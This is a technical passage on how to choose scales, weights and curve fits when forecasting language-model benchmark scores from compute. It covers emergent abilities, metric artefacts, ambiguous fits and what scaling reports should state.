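If the logit of accuracy is linear in log compute, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor. If negative log accuracy, −log p, follows a power law in compute, each tenfold increase shrinks −log p by a constant factor. If log error is linear in log compute, each tenfold increase shrinks the share of wrong answers by a constant factor.

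The assumptions are easier to compare on the original scale. With the logit, a small increase in log C raises the score in proportion to p(1 − p), so progress is fastest at 50%. With negative log accuracy, the rise is proportional to p(−log p), which peaks at about 37%. With log error, it is proportional to 1 − p, so progress is fastest at the lowest scores and slows as the score rises. Log error therefore cannot describe a slow start followed by acceleration.

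The three scales are almost the same when p is near 1, because −log p and (1 − p)/p are both close to 1 − p. They differ greatly near 0, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a step of 2.3 on the logit, 0.41 on log(−log p) and 0.009 on log error.

In this hypothetical example, a model scores 40% at 1× compute and 60% at 10×, and each column extends a straight line through those two points.

| Compute | Raw score | Logit | Negative log accuracy | Log error |
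|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01× | 0% | 12% | 5% | −35% |
| 0.1× | 20% | 23% | 19% | 10% |
| 1× | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10× | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100× | 80% | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| 1,000× | 100% | 88% | 85% | 82% |

Between the two measured points, the four curves stay within about one percentage point of each other, so a good fit there is little help in choosing between them. For example, *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance study of how AI agents improve during long tasks, fitted several curves to average scores against working time rather than compute. A curve that is linear in the logit of the score, taken relative to a fitted ceiling, had a typical error of 0.390 points out of 100, and the equivalent curve for negative log accuracy had an error of 0.402. A straight line in raw scores did clearly worse, at 0.717, though it had one fewer parameter.

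The choice of scale therefore has to be based on how the score arises. The ByteDance team prefers the logit because, in its model of learning, solving some parts of a task helps with solving the rest, which makes progress proportional to p(1 − p). Negative log accuracy suits problems with many steps. If an answer requires m independent steps, each correct with probability q, then −log p = m(−log q), so if one follows a power law, the other does too.

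A narrow range of scores may need no transform. In a simplified model of RL, Cheng and colleagues calculated that a log-sigmoid and an untransformed straight line both stay within 1% of the true curve when the chance of choosing a workable strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points.

### Log error: a "test loss" that is an error rate

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with RL on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They plotted the logarithm of a "test loss" against the logarithm of compute and fitted straight lines. The loss is

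L = 1 − R/R_max

where R is the number of correct solutions on 500 held-out problems and R_max is the total number. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the loss is one minus the pass rate. It has nothing to do with the probabilities of tokens, unlike the held-out loss in pretraining. A loss of 0.44 means that the model got 44% of the problems wrong.

For a model with N parameters, the fitted line is

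log L = −k log C + E, with k = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

The slope k grows with model size but levels off. In one fit to the base models, K_max was 0.135 and N₀ was 13.1 billion. Under that fit, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 1% of errors for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The fits had R² above 0.99, but they are weak evidence for the log scale. The base models' final error rates ran from 94% for the smallest to 44% for the largest, and log error is nearly linear in raw error over the range that any one model covers. If a model's error rate fell from 60% to 44%, a straight line in log error and one in raw error with the same endpoints would differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the 0.8-point standard error of the largest base model's final result over three runs. The results also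 don't show whether the fit holds near a perfect score, because the largest model's line, if extended, would reach a 95% pass rate only after about eight more tenfold increases in compute.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues note that their curves are S-shaped even on the log-log plot, and they offer a second formula:

L = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ/(1 + (D/D₀)^β)

Here D is the amount of training data, L_∞ is an error rate that no model can get below, and λ is the improvement available to a model of that size. For a single model, one minus this formula is exactly the log-sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted to raw pass rates, with data in place of compute. When fitted to the first 30% of the training steps, it closely predicted the rest. The straight line in log error is therefore best treated as a local approximation. Tan and colleagues also warn that the coefficients depend on the test problems,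 so a slope fitted on one benchmark does not apply to another.

### Negative log accuracy: a pretraining result

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used negative log accuracy to predict benchmark scores from pretraining compute. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. A power law in accuracy itself would always slow down as compute grows, but on some benchmarks accuracy first accelerated. They therefore fitted

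−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy. After fitting to the smaller runs, they predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, against 2.5 for a more flexible curve with six parameters. The worst case was GSM8K, at 5.6 points. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss did worse than the direct fit, because the errors of the two stages compound.

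All of this concerns pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues say that instruction tuning and preference optimization may need other formulas. The formula gives an accuracy of zero at zero compute, which suits a model that starts from random weights, but a model may already solve 30% of the problems before any RL. Fitting the logit also gives zero accuracy at zero compute, and fitting log error gives negative scores at low compute.

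A fitter can solve this by treating the starting score as a floor, as the log-sigmoid does. With a starting score R₀ and an asymptote A, the log-sigmoid is a straight line in

log((p − R₀)/(A − p))

The alternative is to leave out the early part of the run and make no claim about it.

### The logit, question by question

The logit of a benchmark score, like the log-odds of a win rate averaged over prompts, can bend even when progress is steady, because the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly are its ability minus the question's difficulty. Half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, and the model's ability rises from −3 to 3 in six equal steps. The score goes from 25% to 37%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 63% and 75%. Its logit rises by 0.55, 0.33, 0.20, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.55, which looks like a plateau followed by a recovery.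 The plateau appears because there are no questions of medium difficulty. The average of the individual questions' logits rises by exactly 1 at each step.

Averaging the logits of individual questions is rarely possible, because a question that a model always or never gets right has an infinite logit. Logarithms can also be taken before or after averaging. The GPT-4 technical report extrapolated the average of the log pass rates of individual programming problems, while Schaeffer and colleagues used the logarithm of the average pass rate. These two quantities can follow different curves.

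Item response theory, developed for human exams, avoids the infinite values by estimating ability from all the questions together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use its two-parameter model:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability. Each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. This is a Bradley-Terry match between the model and the question, with d added. The researchers assume that θ is linear in log compute. They predict a benchmark score by averaging the model's probability of success over all the questions, so the score doesn't have to be linear in log compute, and the shape of its curve depends on the mix of questions.

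The main gain is that evaluating new models takes far fewer questions. Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints of small models, pretrained on 25 different data mixtures, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the question parameters from five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark and tried to predict how the mixtures would rank at 1 billion parameters from the results of smaller models. Their method did as well as the best standard fits on three benchmarks and better on four. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions are too alike to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

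Ability estimates can also predict performance on harder questions. Abilities estimated on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, predicted the scaling curve on the harder ARC-Challenge. This could help when a model nears the maximum score on its benchmark partway through a scaling series. But the method requires knowing how difficult the harder questions are, which is estimated from other models' answers, and Truong and colleagues warn that difficulties measured under one evaluation set-up may not apply under another.

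The method works best with probabilities rather than right-or-wrong answers. In a simulation of a simpler model without d, probabilities from two models were enough to estimate the question difficulties accurately, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 models. But the simulated probabilities had an error of only 0.01. Measuring a success rate that precisely would take about 2,500 attempts on a question that a model gets right half the time, so 16 attempts per problem would bring a much smaller gain.

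Truong and colleagues tested their method on pretraining and repeated sampling, but not on successive checkpoints of an RL run, where a single ability θ per model may be too simple. When discriminations are positive, a higher θ raises the chance of success on every question, so pass@1 and pass@256 must rise together. The method therefore cannot reproduce the results of several RL runs that raised pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Before using it on RL checkpoints, a fitter should check whether success falls on some questions as the average rises.

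### How noise changes with the scale

A transform stretches the measurement error along with the score. By the delta method, the standard error on the new scale is approximately the standard error of the score times the slope of the transform at that point. For n independent questions, the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the logit has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), so the standard error of the logit is

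1/√(n p(1 − p))

With 1,000 questions, this is 0.06 at 50% and 0.23 at 98%. The table gives the standard errors on all the scales.

| Score | Raw score | Logit | log(−log p) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 98% | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Ordinary least squares gives every point the same weight. On the logit scale, a point at 50% should get about 13 times the weight of one at 98%, because the ideal weight is one over the squared standard error. Five more correct answers out of 1,000 raise the logit by 0.02 at 50% but by 0.29 at 98%. The points near 98% are often the last in the series, where they most influence the slope, so a little luck there can look like a change in the trend. Weighting each point by n p(1 − p) fixes this. Taking p from the fitted curve is better than taking it from the measurement, because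 otherwise a lucky high score would also change its own weight.

The problem is reversed on the raw scale. Scores near 98% are the most precise there, so an unweighted fit gives them too little weight.

These formulas account only for error from sampling questions and answers. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, part of that error is the same for every checkpoint and does not affect the trend. Differences between training runs add error that more questions cannot remove and that only repeated runs can measure.

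### Chance accuracy

A model that guesses on a four-option test scores about 25%, so none of the three scales starts in the right place. The usual correction is

p′ = (p − g)/(1 − g)

where g is the chance score. A score of 25% becomes 0, and 100% stays at 100%. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses with a success rate of g.

The value of g is not always one over the number of options. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it for several benchmarks by training ten very small models and averaging their scores. For ARC-Challenge they got 21.5%. The choice of g matters mainly near chance. A raw score of 30% becomes 6.7% if g is 25% and 10.8% if g is 21.5%, a gap of 0.53 on the logit scale. At a raw score of 90%, the gap is only 0.05. Scores below g become negative, so they have no logarithm. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted their power law only to runs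 at least five percentage points above chance.

Most mathematics and programming problems need no such correction, because a random answer is almost never right. Win rates should not be corrected this way either, because 50% means the two models are evenly matched, and a weaker model can score below that.

### Wrong answer keys and assumed ceilings

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key, its score cannot exceed 97%. The logit of a score p with a ceiling c is log(p/(c − p)), the ordinary logit of p/c. The table shows how the choice of ceiling changes the size of two steps.

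| Assumed ceiling | From 80% to 90% | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 98% | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 97% | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| 96% | 1.10 | 1.85 |

Suppose that three checkpoints, each with ten times the compute of the one before, score 80%, 90% and 95%. On the plain logit, the two gains are nearly equal. With a ceiling of 97%, the second gain is 30% larger than the first. This acceleration is real if 3% of the answer keys are wrong, and the plain logit doesn't show it, but if all the keys are correct, the assumed ceiling creates it. The ceiling also magnifies noise. With 1,000 questions, it raises the standard error of the transformed score at 95% from 0.15 to 0.35.

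Researchers can't tell which ceiling is right from the scores alone, but they can check the answer keys for errors. If a model scores 95% on 1,000 questions, they have only 50 failures to read, and those include every question with a wrong key as long as the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Fitting the ceiling is less reliable. Krajewski and colleagues added a constant E to their formula, which puts the ceiling at e^(−E). They got ceilings of 90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA, which they consider meaningful. Seven benchmarks kept a ceiling of 100%. They also got 77.6% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS, where every run in the fit was far from a perfect score, and judged both unlikely to be correct. Yet on WebQS, fitting the ceiling reduced the average forecast error from 1.7 percentage points to 0.3. A fitted ceiling can improve a short forecast just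 by changing the curve's shape, so the improvement is not evidence that the ceiling exists.

### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

Scores of 0 and 1 have infinite logits. Dropping these points biases the fit, because it removes the luckiest results at the top and the unluckiest at the bottom. Replacing 1 with a number just below it makes the logit arbitrary, since 0.999 gives 6.9 and 0.9999 gives 9.2.

A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to the counts. With c correct answers out of n, the corrected logit is

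log((c + 0.5)/(n − c + 0.5))

A perfect score on 30 questions then becomes 4.1, and one on 1,000 questions becomes 7.6. The larger test is stronger evidence of a high success rate, so its higher value makes sense. But the size of the test now determines where the point falls, and a series that ends in several perfect scores will appear to level off there. Only more attempts or harder questions can show whether the model is still improving.

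### Converting predictions back

A forecast of 2.94 on the logit scale converts back to a pass rate of 95%. This is the median forecast, and the average is lower because the conversion is curved. An error of 1 upwards on the logit scale raises the pass rate to 98%, but an error of 1 downwards lowers it to 87%. If the forecast's uncertainty is normal with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the average pass rate is about 93%. Below 50%, the converted value is lower than the average.

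Converting a forecast of log error back to an error rate always underestimates the average error rate. If the log error has a standard deviation of s, the average error rate is e^(s²/2) times the converted value. For example, with s = 0.5, a converted forecast of 10% errors corresponds to an average of 11.3%.

To estimate the average score, one can simulate many values on the transformed scale, convert each back to the original scale, and average the results. The ends of a prediction interval can be converted directly because the conversion preserves the order of the values.

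### Transforming the data or fitting a bounded curve

A fitter can also leave the scores alone and fit a curve that stays between 0 and 1. Khatri and colleagues did this with their log-sigmoid, fitting it to raw pass rates by least squares. If the number of correct answers is known, a binomial likelihood is usually better than least squares. For c_i correct answers out of n_i at point i, the fitter chooses the curve that maximizes

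Σ [c_i log p_i + (n_i − c_i) log(1 − p_i)]

where p_i is the curve's prediction. One possible curve is

p = g + (A − g)/(1 + e^(−(a + b log C)))

with a floor g and a ceiling A. With g = 0 and A = 1, this is ordinary logistic regression.

The likelihood weights each point correctly for its sampling error, even if the checkpoints had different numbers of questions. It also works with perfect scores without a correction, since 30 correct answers out of 30 have probability p³⁰. These advantages matter most near 0 and 1. But the likelihood does not make an unknown ceiling easier to estimate.

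The binomial formula also assumes that sampling is the only source of error. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, repeated runs differed by much more than the sampling error, so a binomial fit to one of them would give error margins much too narrow. With repeated runs, one can instead fit the curve to each run separately and estimate the margins from the spread of the results.

Transforming the data is better when most scores lie between about 10% and 90% and the aim is to check whether a trend is straight or to compare slopes. It is also the practical choice when a study reports percentages without the number of attempts. The binomial likelihood is better when scores come close to 0 or 1, test sizes vary, or the curve needs a floor and a ceiling, but it does not apply directly to scores that are not counts, such as a judge's average preference probability. With either method, the fitter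 should compare forecasts in percentage points on later checkpoints, because R² on the logit and R² on log error measure the spread of different quantities.

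## Testing whether a trend belongs to the model or to the metric

A curve's shape depends on the metric and its scale as well as on the model, so a sudden rise in a score may not come from a sudden change in the model. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. If that is right, scaling fits cannot forecast the abilities for which a forecast would be most useful.

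### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. An exact-match score gives full credit if every part of an answer is right and none otherwise. If an answer takes five steps, and each is independently correct with probability *p*, the whole answer is correct with probability *p*⁵.

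| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per step rises by 0.2 from the first row to the second and again from the second to the third, while whole-answer accuracy rises by 14 percentage points and then 42. A small test exaggerates the contrast. With 30 problems, a model in the first row has a 39% chance of solving none, which would make the ability look absent.

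Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 family models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

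They also examined a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the listed cases used either exact match or a metric that gives a point when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Finally, they produced a jump on purpose in image-compression networks. The networks' reconstruction error fell steadily, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

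*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes that last case. Each answer has a continuous quality, and the benchmark score is the share of answers whose quality is above a threshold. For example, quality might be normally distributed, with an average that starts three standard deviations below the threshold and rises by one standard deviation with each tenfold increase in compute. The successive scores would then be 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

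The GPT-3 test covered only four model sizes, so its smooth curves pass through few points. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models. If the five steps always succeed or fail together, whole-answer accuracy equals per-step accuracy, so the metric creates no jump.

Their search for jumps across BIG-Bench used a score that divides the total change by the typical change between neighboring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a counterexample in which results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5 (85/10), below the search's threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. Such a search can also easily produce false positives, because BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, and some of those 88,000 combinations will show a jump by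 chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models never acquire abilities suddenly, only that some reported cases are artefacts.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. On eight of them, scores improved from the start. On the other four (the exam question sets MMLU and C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores at all three model sizes stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

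For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), started to fall before the threshold, but they argue that this early fall was not real progress. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so the score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 without any gain in knowledge.

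That argument also weakens one of the earlier results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect the Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth curve mostly reflected small models becoming less overconfident.

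Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat until the loss falls below 2.2, then climb gradually. A curve fitted to the flat part would wrongly predict no progress. They tried continuous metrics only on multiple-choice exams, so their GSM8K thresholds could still result from exact-match scoring.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. They used 200 random seeds at each model size, where a seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, more runs succeeded and the average score rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped.

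This can mislead someone who trains one model per size. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily across the four sizes (22%, 39%, 56% and 73%), but the most likely results from single runs jump from 5% at the first two sizes to 90% at the last two.

Zhao and colleagues' second experiment is closer to post-training. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained the copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the scores formed two clusters. One was near 0%, because those models did not answer in the required format, and the other was at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. The log-likelihood of the answers, a continuous metric, also formed clusters,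 and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that its distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). Thresholding therefore did not create the clusters, although much of the difference between them comes from whether the models learned the answer format.

The most direct evidence of sudden change comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and tracked the probability of the correct next token on single prompts, such as one that requires copying an earlier sequence. This probability stayed very low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average for larger models.

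Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. Doing this for the 16 most influential attention heads recovered most of the gain, so the jump in probability came with an identifiable change inside the model. "Abrupt" means within one interval between checkpoints, which was 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run.

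### What this means for post-training

An exact-match jump is not evidence of a sudden change in the model, and, as the Brier score shows, a smooth curve under another metric is not evidence of steady progress either. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude from the literature that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling on benchmarks but do not eliminate it. They cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

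None of these experiments followed a language model through RL, where the training reward, not just the metric, is often all-or-nothing. If a model makes 16 attempts at the five-step problem, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 40% at an accuracy per step of 0.5 and 95% at 0.7. In methods such as GRPO, which compare attempts at the same problem, a problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to learning. The model may therefore learn faster once it solves more problems. That acceleration would be real, so a smoother metric would not remove it.

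Continuous metrics are also harder to define after RL. On a multiple-choice test, the metric can be the probability the model assigns to the correct option. A reasoning model may reach the right answer by writing many different solutions, so the probability of one reference solution is a poor measure of whether it can solve the problem. Practical substitutes are the success rate over many attempts at each problem and partial credit, such as the share of unit tests a program passes.

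Even a jump that comes entirely from scoring can matter to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Researchers can still model accuracy per step and convert the forecast into whole-answer accuracy if the errors are independent enough.

### How a metric can hide change

The opposite error is to miss a real change, and smooth metrics can cause it. If accuracy per step rises from 0.98 to 0.998, average partial credit goes up by less than two points, which looks like saturation. On a task with 50 steps, the same improvement raises whole-task success from 36% to 90%. Developers of AI agents for long tasks would miss most of their progress if they followed the advice to use linear metrics and used only those.

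Averaging over easy and hard problems can also hide change. If success rises from 80% to 95% on the easy half of a benchmark and falls from 20% to 5% on the hard half, the average stays at 50%. The crossing pass@k curves came from shifts of this kind. Averaging can also turn many sudden changes into one smooth curve. If a model learns each of 1,000 problems abruptly but at a different time, the benchmark score rises gradually, and even a good fit to that score can't predict when the model will learn a particular problem.

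Effects smaller than the noise in a metric are hard to detect. With 200 problems and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independently measured scores has a standard error of 5 points. A real gain of three points therefore can't reliably be distinguished from noise.

All-or-nothing metrics can hide differences between models that score near zero. When MMLU made up only 5% of the training mixture, most of Zhao and colleagues' models scored close to 0%, but their log-likelihoods still fell into separate clusters.

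### A test procedure

A fitter can check for both errors in six steps. Only the last requires more training.

1. Score the same stored outputs in several ways, including whole-answer accuracy, partial credit, pass@k for several k, and the share of answers that the grader could read. The outputs are identical, so any difference in shape comes from the metrics. If accuracy jumps but partial credit does not, suspect the scoring. If the share of readable answers jumps at the same point, the model has probably learned the format.

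2. Split the problems by how often the starting model solved them, and plot each group separately. This detects opposite movements that cancel in the average, and groups that have reached their ceiling. Use one set of attempts to form the groups and another to measure the starting score. A problem with a true success rate of 10% has a 19% chance of yielding no success in 16 attempts, so a group of "never solved" problems will appear to improve even without training.

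3. Simulate scores from a smooth trend. Assume that accuracy per step, or the log-odds of success on each problem, changes steadily with compute, then generate results with the real number of problems and attempts. Repeat this many times and see how often the observed shape appears. This detects jumps and plateaus that the scoring and the sample size can produce by themselves.

4. Withhold the points with the most compute, choose the curve without looking at them, and predict them. This detects curves that describe the fitted range but do not extrapolate. Compare the error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the score stays where it was. If the score barely changes over the withheld range, almost any curve will pass.

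5. Fit rival curves, and for each of them record every asymptote that fits about equally well. This detects ceilings that come from the formula or the fitting software and not from the data.

6. Repeat the training with different seeds. This detects clusters of outcomes, and trends no larger than the difference between runs. If 30% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail 34% of the time, and ten will all fail 3% of the time. When runs cluster, report the share that succeed and the average score of those runs separately.

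To illustrate the third step, suppose accuracy per step in the five-step example rises smoothly from 0.7 to 0.9. This trend predicts a jump of 42 points, with a standard error of about 4 points from sampling 200 problems. An observed jump of 45 points needs no further explanation, while one of 60 points would be evidence against this particular trend. A match is weaker evidence for the trend, because a flexible enough hidden trend can reproduce any curve. It helps to estimate the trend from partial credit or other problems rather than from the jump itself.

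*From Approximation to Emergence* adds two checks for jumps that remain after the other checks. Researchers can vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them, since the model may have learned to use the examples rather than to do the task. They can also look for internal measures that start to change before the score does.

Poor tuning can distort a trend even when the metric is sound. In pretraining experiments, Lourie and colleagues drew training settings at random and found that 7.9% came close to the best loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. With four random settings per size, the chance of finding at least one good one is about 28% for the small models and 73% for the large ones. This makes small models look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of scale. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law with 4 settings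 per size, but got an accurate one with 256. An RL fit that compares model sizes also needs to be checked for poor tuning.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree on the forecast

The fifth step matters because very different parameters can describe the same measurements. In the log-sigmoid, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the asymptote, C_mid the midpoint and B the exponent. When compute C is far below the midpoint, the curve is approximately

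R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B

The data then determine B and the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, but not A itself. Doubling the total gain, A − R₀, and multiplying the midpoint, C_mid, by 2^(1/B) leaves the early curve unchanged. Only measurements near or beyond the midpoint can distinguish the two fits.

The table shows three hypothetical log-sigmoids that start from 0.30 and agree at 1,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours. Their midpoints are 8,000, about 17,600 and about 29,900 GPU-hours, and their exponents are 1.00, 0.88 and 0.83.

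| GPU-hours | Asymptote 0.60 | Asymptote 0.75 | Asymptote 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.395 |
| 8,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 16,000 | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| 80,000 | 0.573 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

Up to 8,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, less than the variation Khatri and colleagues found between repeated runs. They differ by 2.4 points after one doubling of compute, and by more than 14 at ten times the fitted range. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given score can differ even more. The first curve reaches 0.59 at 232,000 GPU-hours and the third at about 27,600, because the first is nearly flat as it approaches that score.

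Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem for power laws fitted to pretraining loss. On synthetic data, they found two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the compute in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

They also refitted four published sets of real training runs with the standard procedure, which starts a local search from thousands of points and keeps the best result. Other parameters that fitted at least as well gave compute estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from the search, which left errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, and the rest came from the data.

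Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the parameter space into boxes and calculates the lowest error any fit in each box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit and subdivides the others, which yields a guaranteed range. For a power law with three parameters, computing each end of the range took less than a minute. With five parameters, the guarantee took too much computation at the tolerances needed, so they searched for extreme fits without it. The true ranges for the real data may therefore be wider than the ones they found.

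For a log-sigmoid, a simpler method is usually enough. Khatri and colleagues' grid search already finds the best fit for each candidate asymptote, so a fitter only has to record the errors. The range should be all asymptotes whose error is close to the minimum, with "close" defined by the noise. A fixed 1% threshold would be too strict for noisy data, where the minimum error depends partly on chance. If repeated runs differ by 1.5 points, a curve that misses the data by that much is still a candidate.

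A narrow forecast range applies only to the chosen formula, so other formulas, such as the log-linear curve, need their own forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei also leave out randomness between training runs, and including it would widen the range further.

### Whether a fit stays valid as methods improve

A fit can pass all six checks and still become outdated when post-training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests this across thousands of post-trained open-weight models. For each amount of compute used to pretrain the base model, it estimates the benchmark score that 98% of models do not exceed. This boundary approximates what good post-training can achieve. The fitted curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute.

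The study divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period, and checked it in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two of these, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, mainly test expert knowledge, and the other two, BBH and MuSR, test reasoning. The boundary moved up on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

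A tolerance of two percentage points is loose for a boundary meant to have 98% of models below it. The share below can be at most two points too high, and if it is two points too low, twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended. The average error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve, 2.4 for a more flexible curve, and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it tests stability over time but not extrapolation to larger amounts of compute.

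A boundary that is stable from one period to the next can still shift over years. In a separate fit to data from 2022 to 2026, the same study estimates that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks. Some of this increase may come from newer models of that size being trained on more data, and therefore with more compute. But a developer still needs to account for the date as well as the compute budget when forecasting mathematics scores.

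Scores can also rise because test problems have entered the training data. The study checked for this on AIME 2025 by predicting each model's score from its result on MATH-500, an older benchmark, with both scores on the logit scale. Models released after AIME 2025 scored somewhat higher than predicted, but with 90 models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible. The same comparison works within a training run. If scores on one benchmark suddenly rise relative to scores on similar ones, it is worth searching the training data for leaked problems.

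### What a report must state

Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore LaMDA's answers only because they were public, and could not do the same for several other models with reported jumps. For another team to refit a post-training curve, a report should include:

- Every measured point, with its compute in operations and GPU-hours, its training step, and its KL divergence if that is the horizontal axis. The report should mark the points that the fit left out and explain why.
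- The starting model, the training data and the recipe, with the date of every change during the run. Readers also need to know whether the points are checkpoints of one run or the ends of separate runs.
- How the researchers chose the training settings, and how many they tried at each scale.
- The test problems and the exact formula for the metric, along with the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the version of the grader.
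- The number of attempts and successes for each problem at each checkpoint, and the outputs themselves where possible.
- For win rates, the judge's version and prompt, the opponent, the order of the answers, the treatment of ties, and the scores of any anchor set. For gold reward, the model that produced it and the definitions of its zero and its unit.
- The fitted formula with all its parameters, including the starting rate R₀ of a log-sigmoid and any values that the researchers fixed in advance.
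- The fitting error that the software minimized, the weights of the points, the limits and starting values of the search, and the range of asymptotes and forecasts that fit about equally well.
- Which points the researchers withheld, whether they chose the curve before seeing them, and how large the prediction errors were in the metric's own units.
- The result of every seed, including runs that failed or collapsed.
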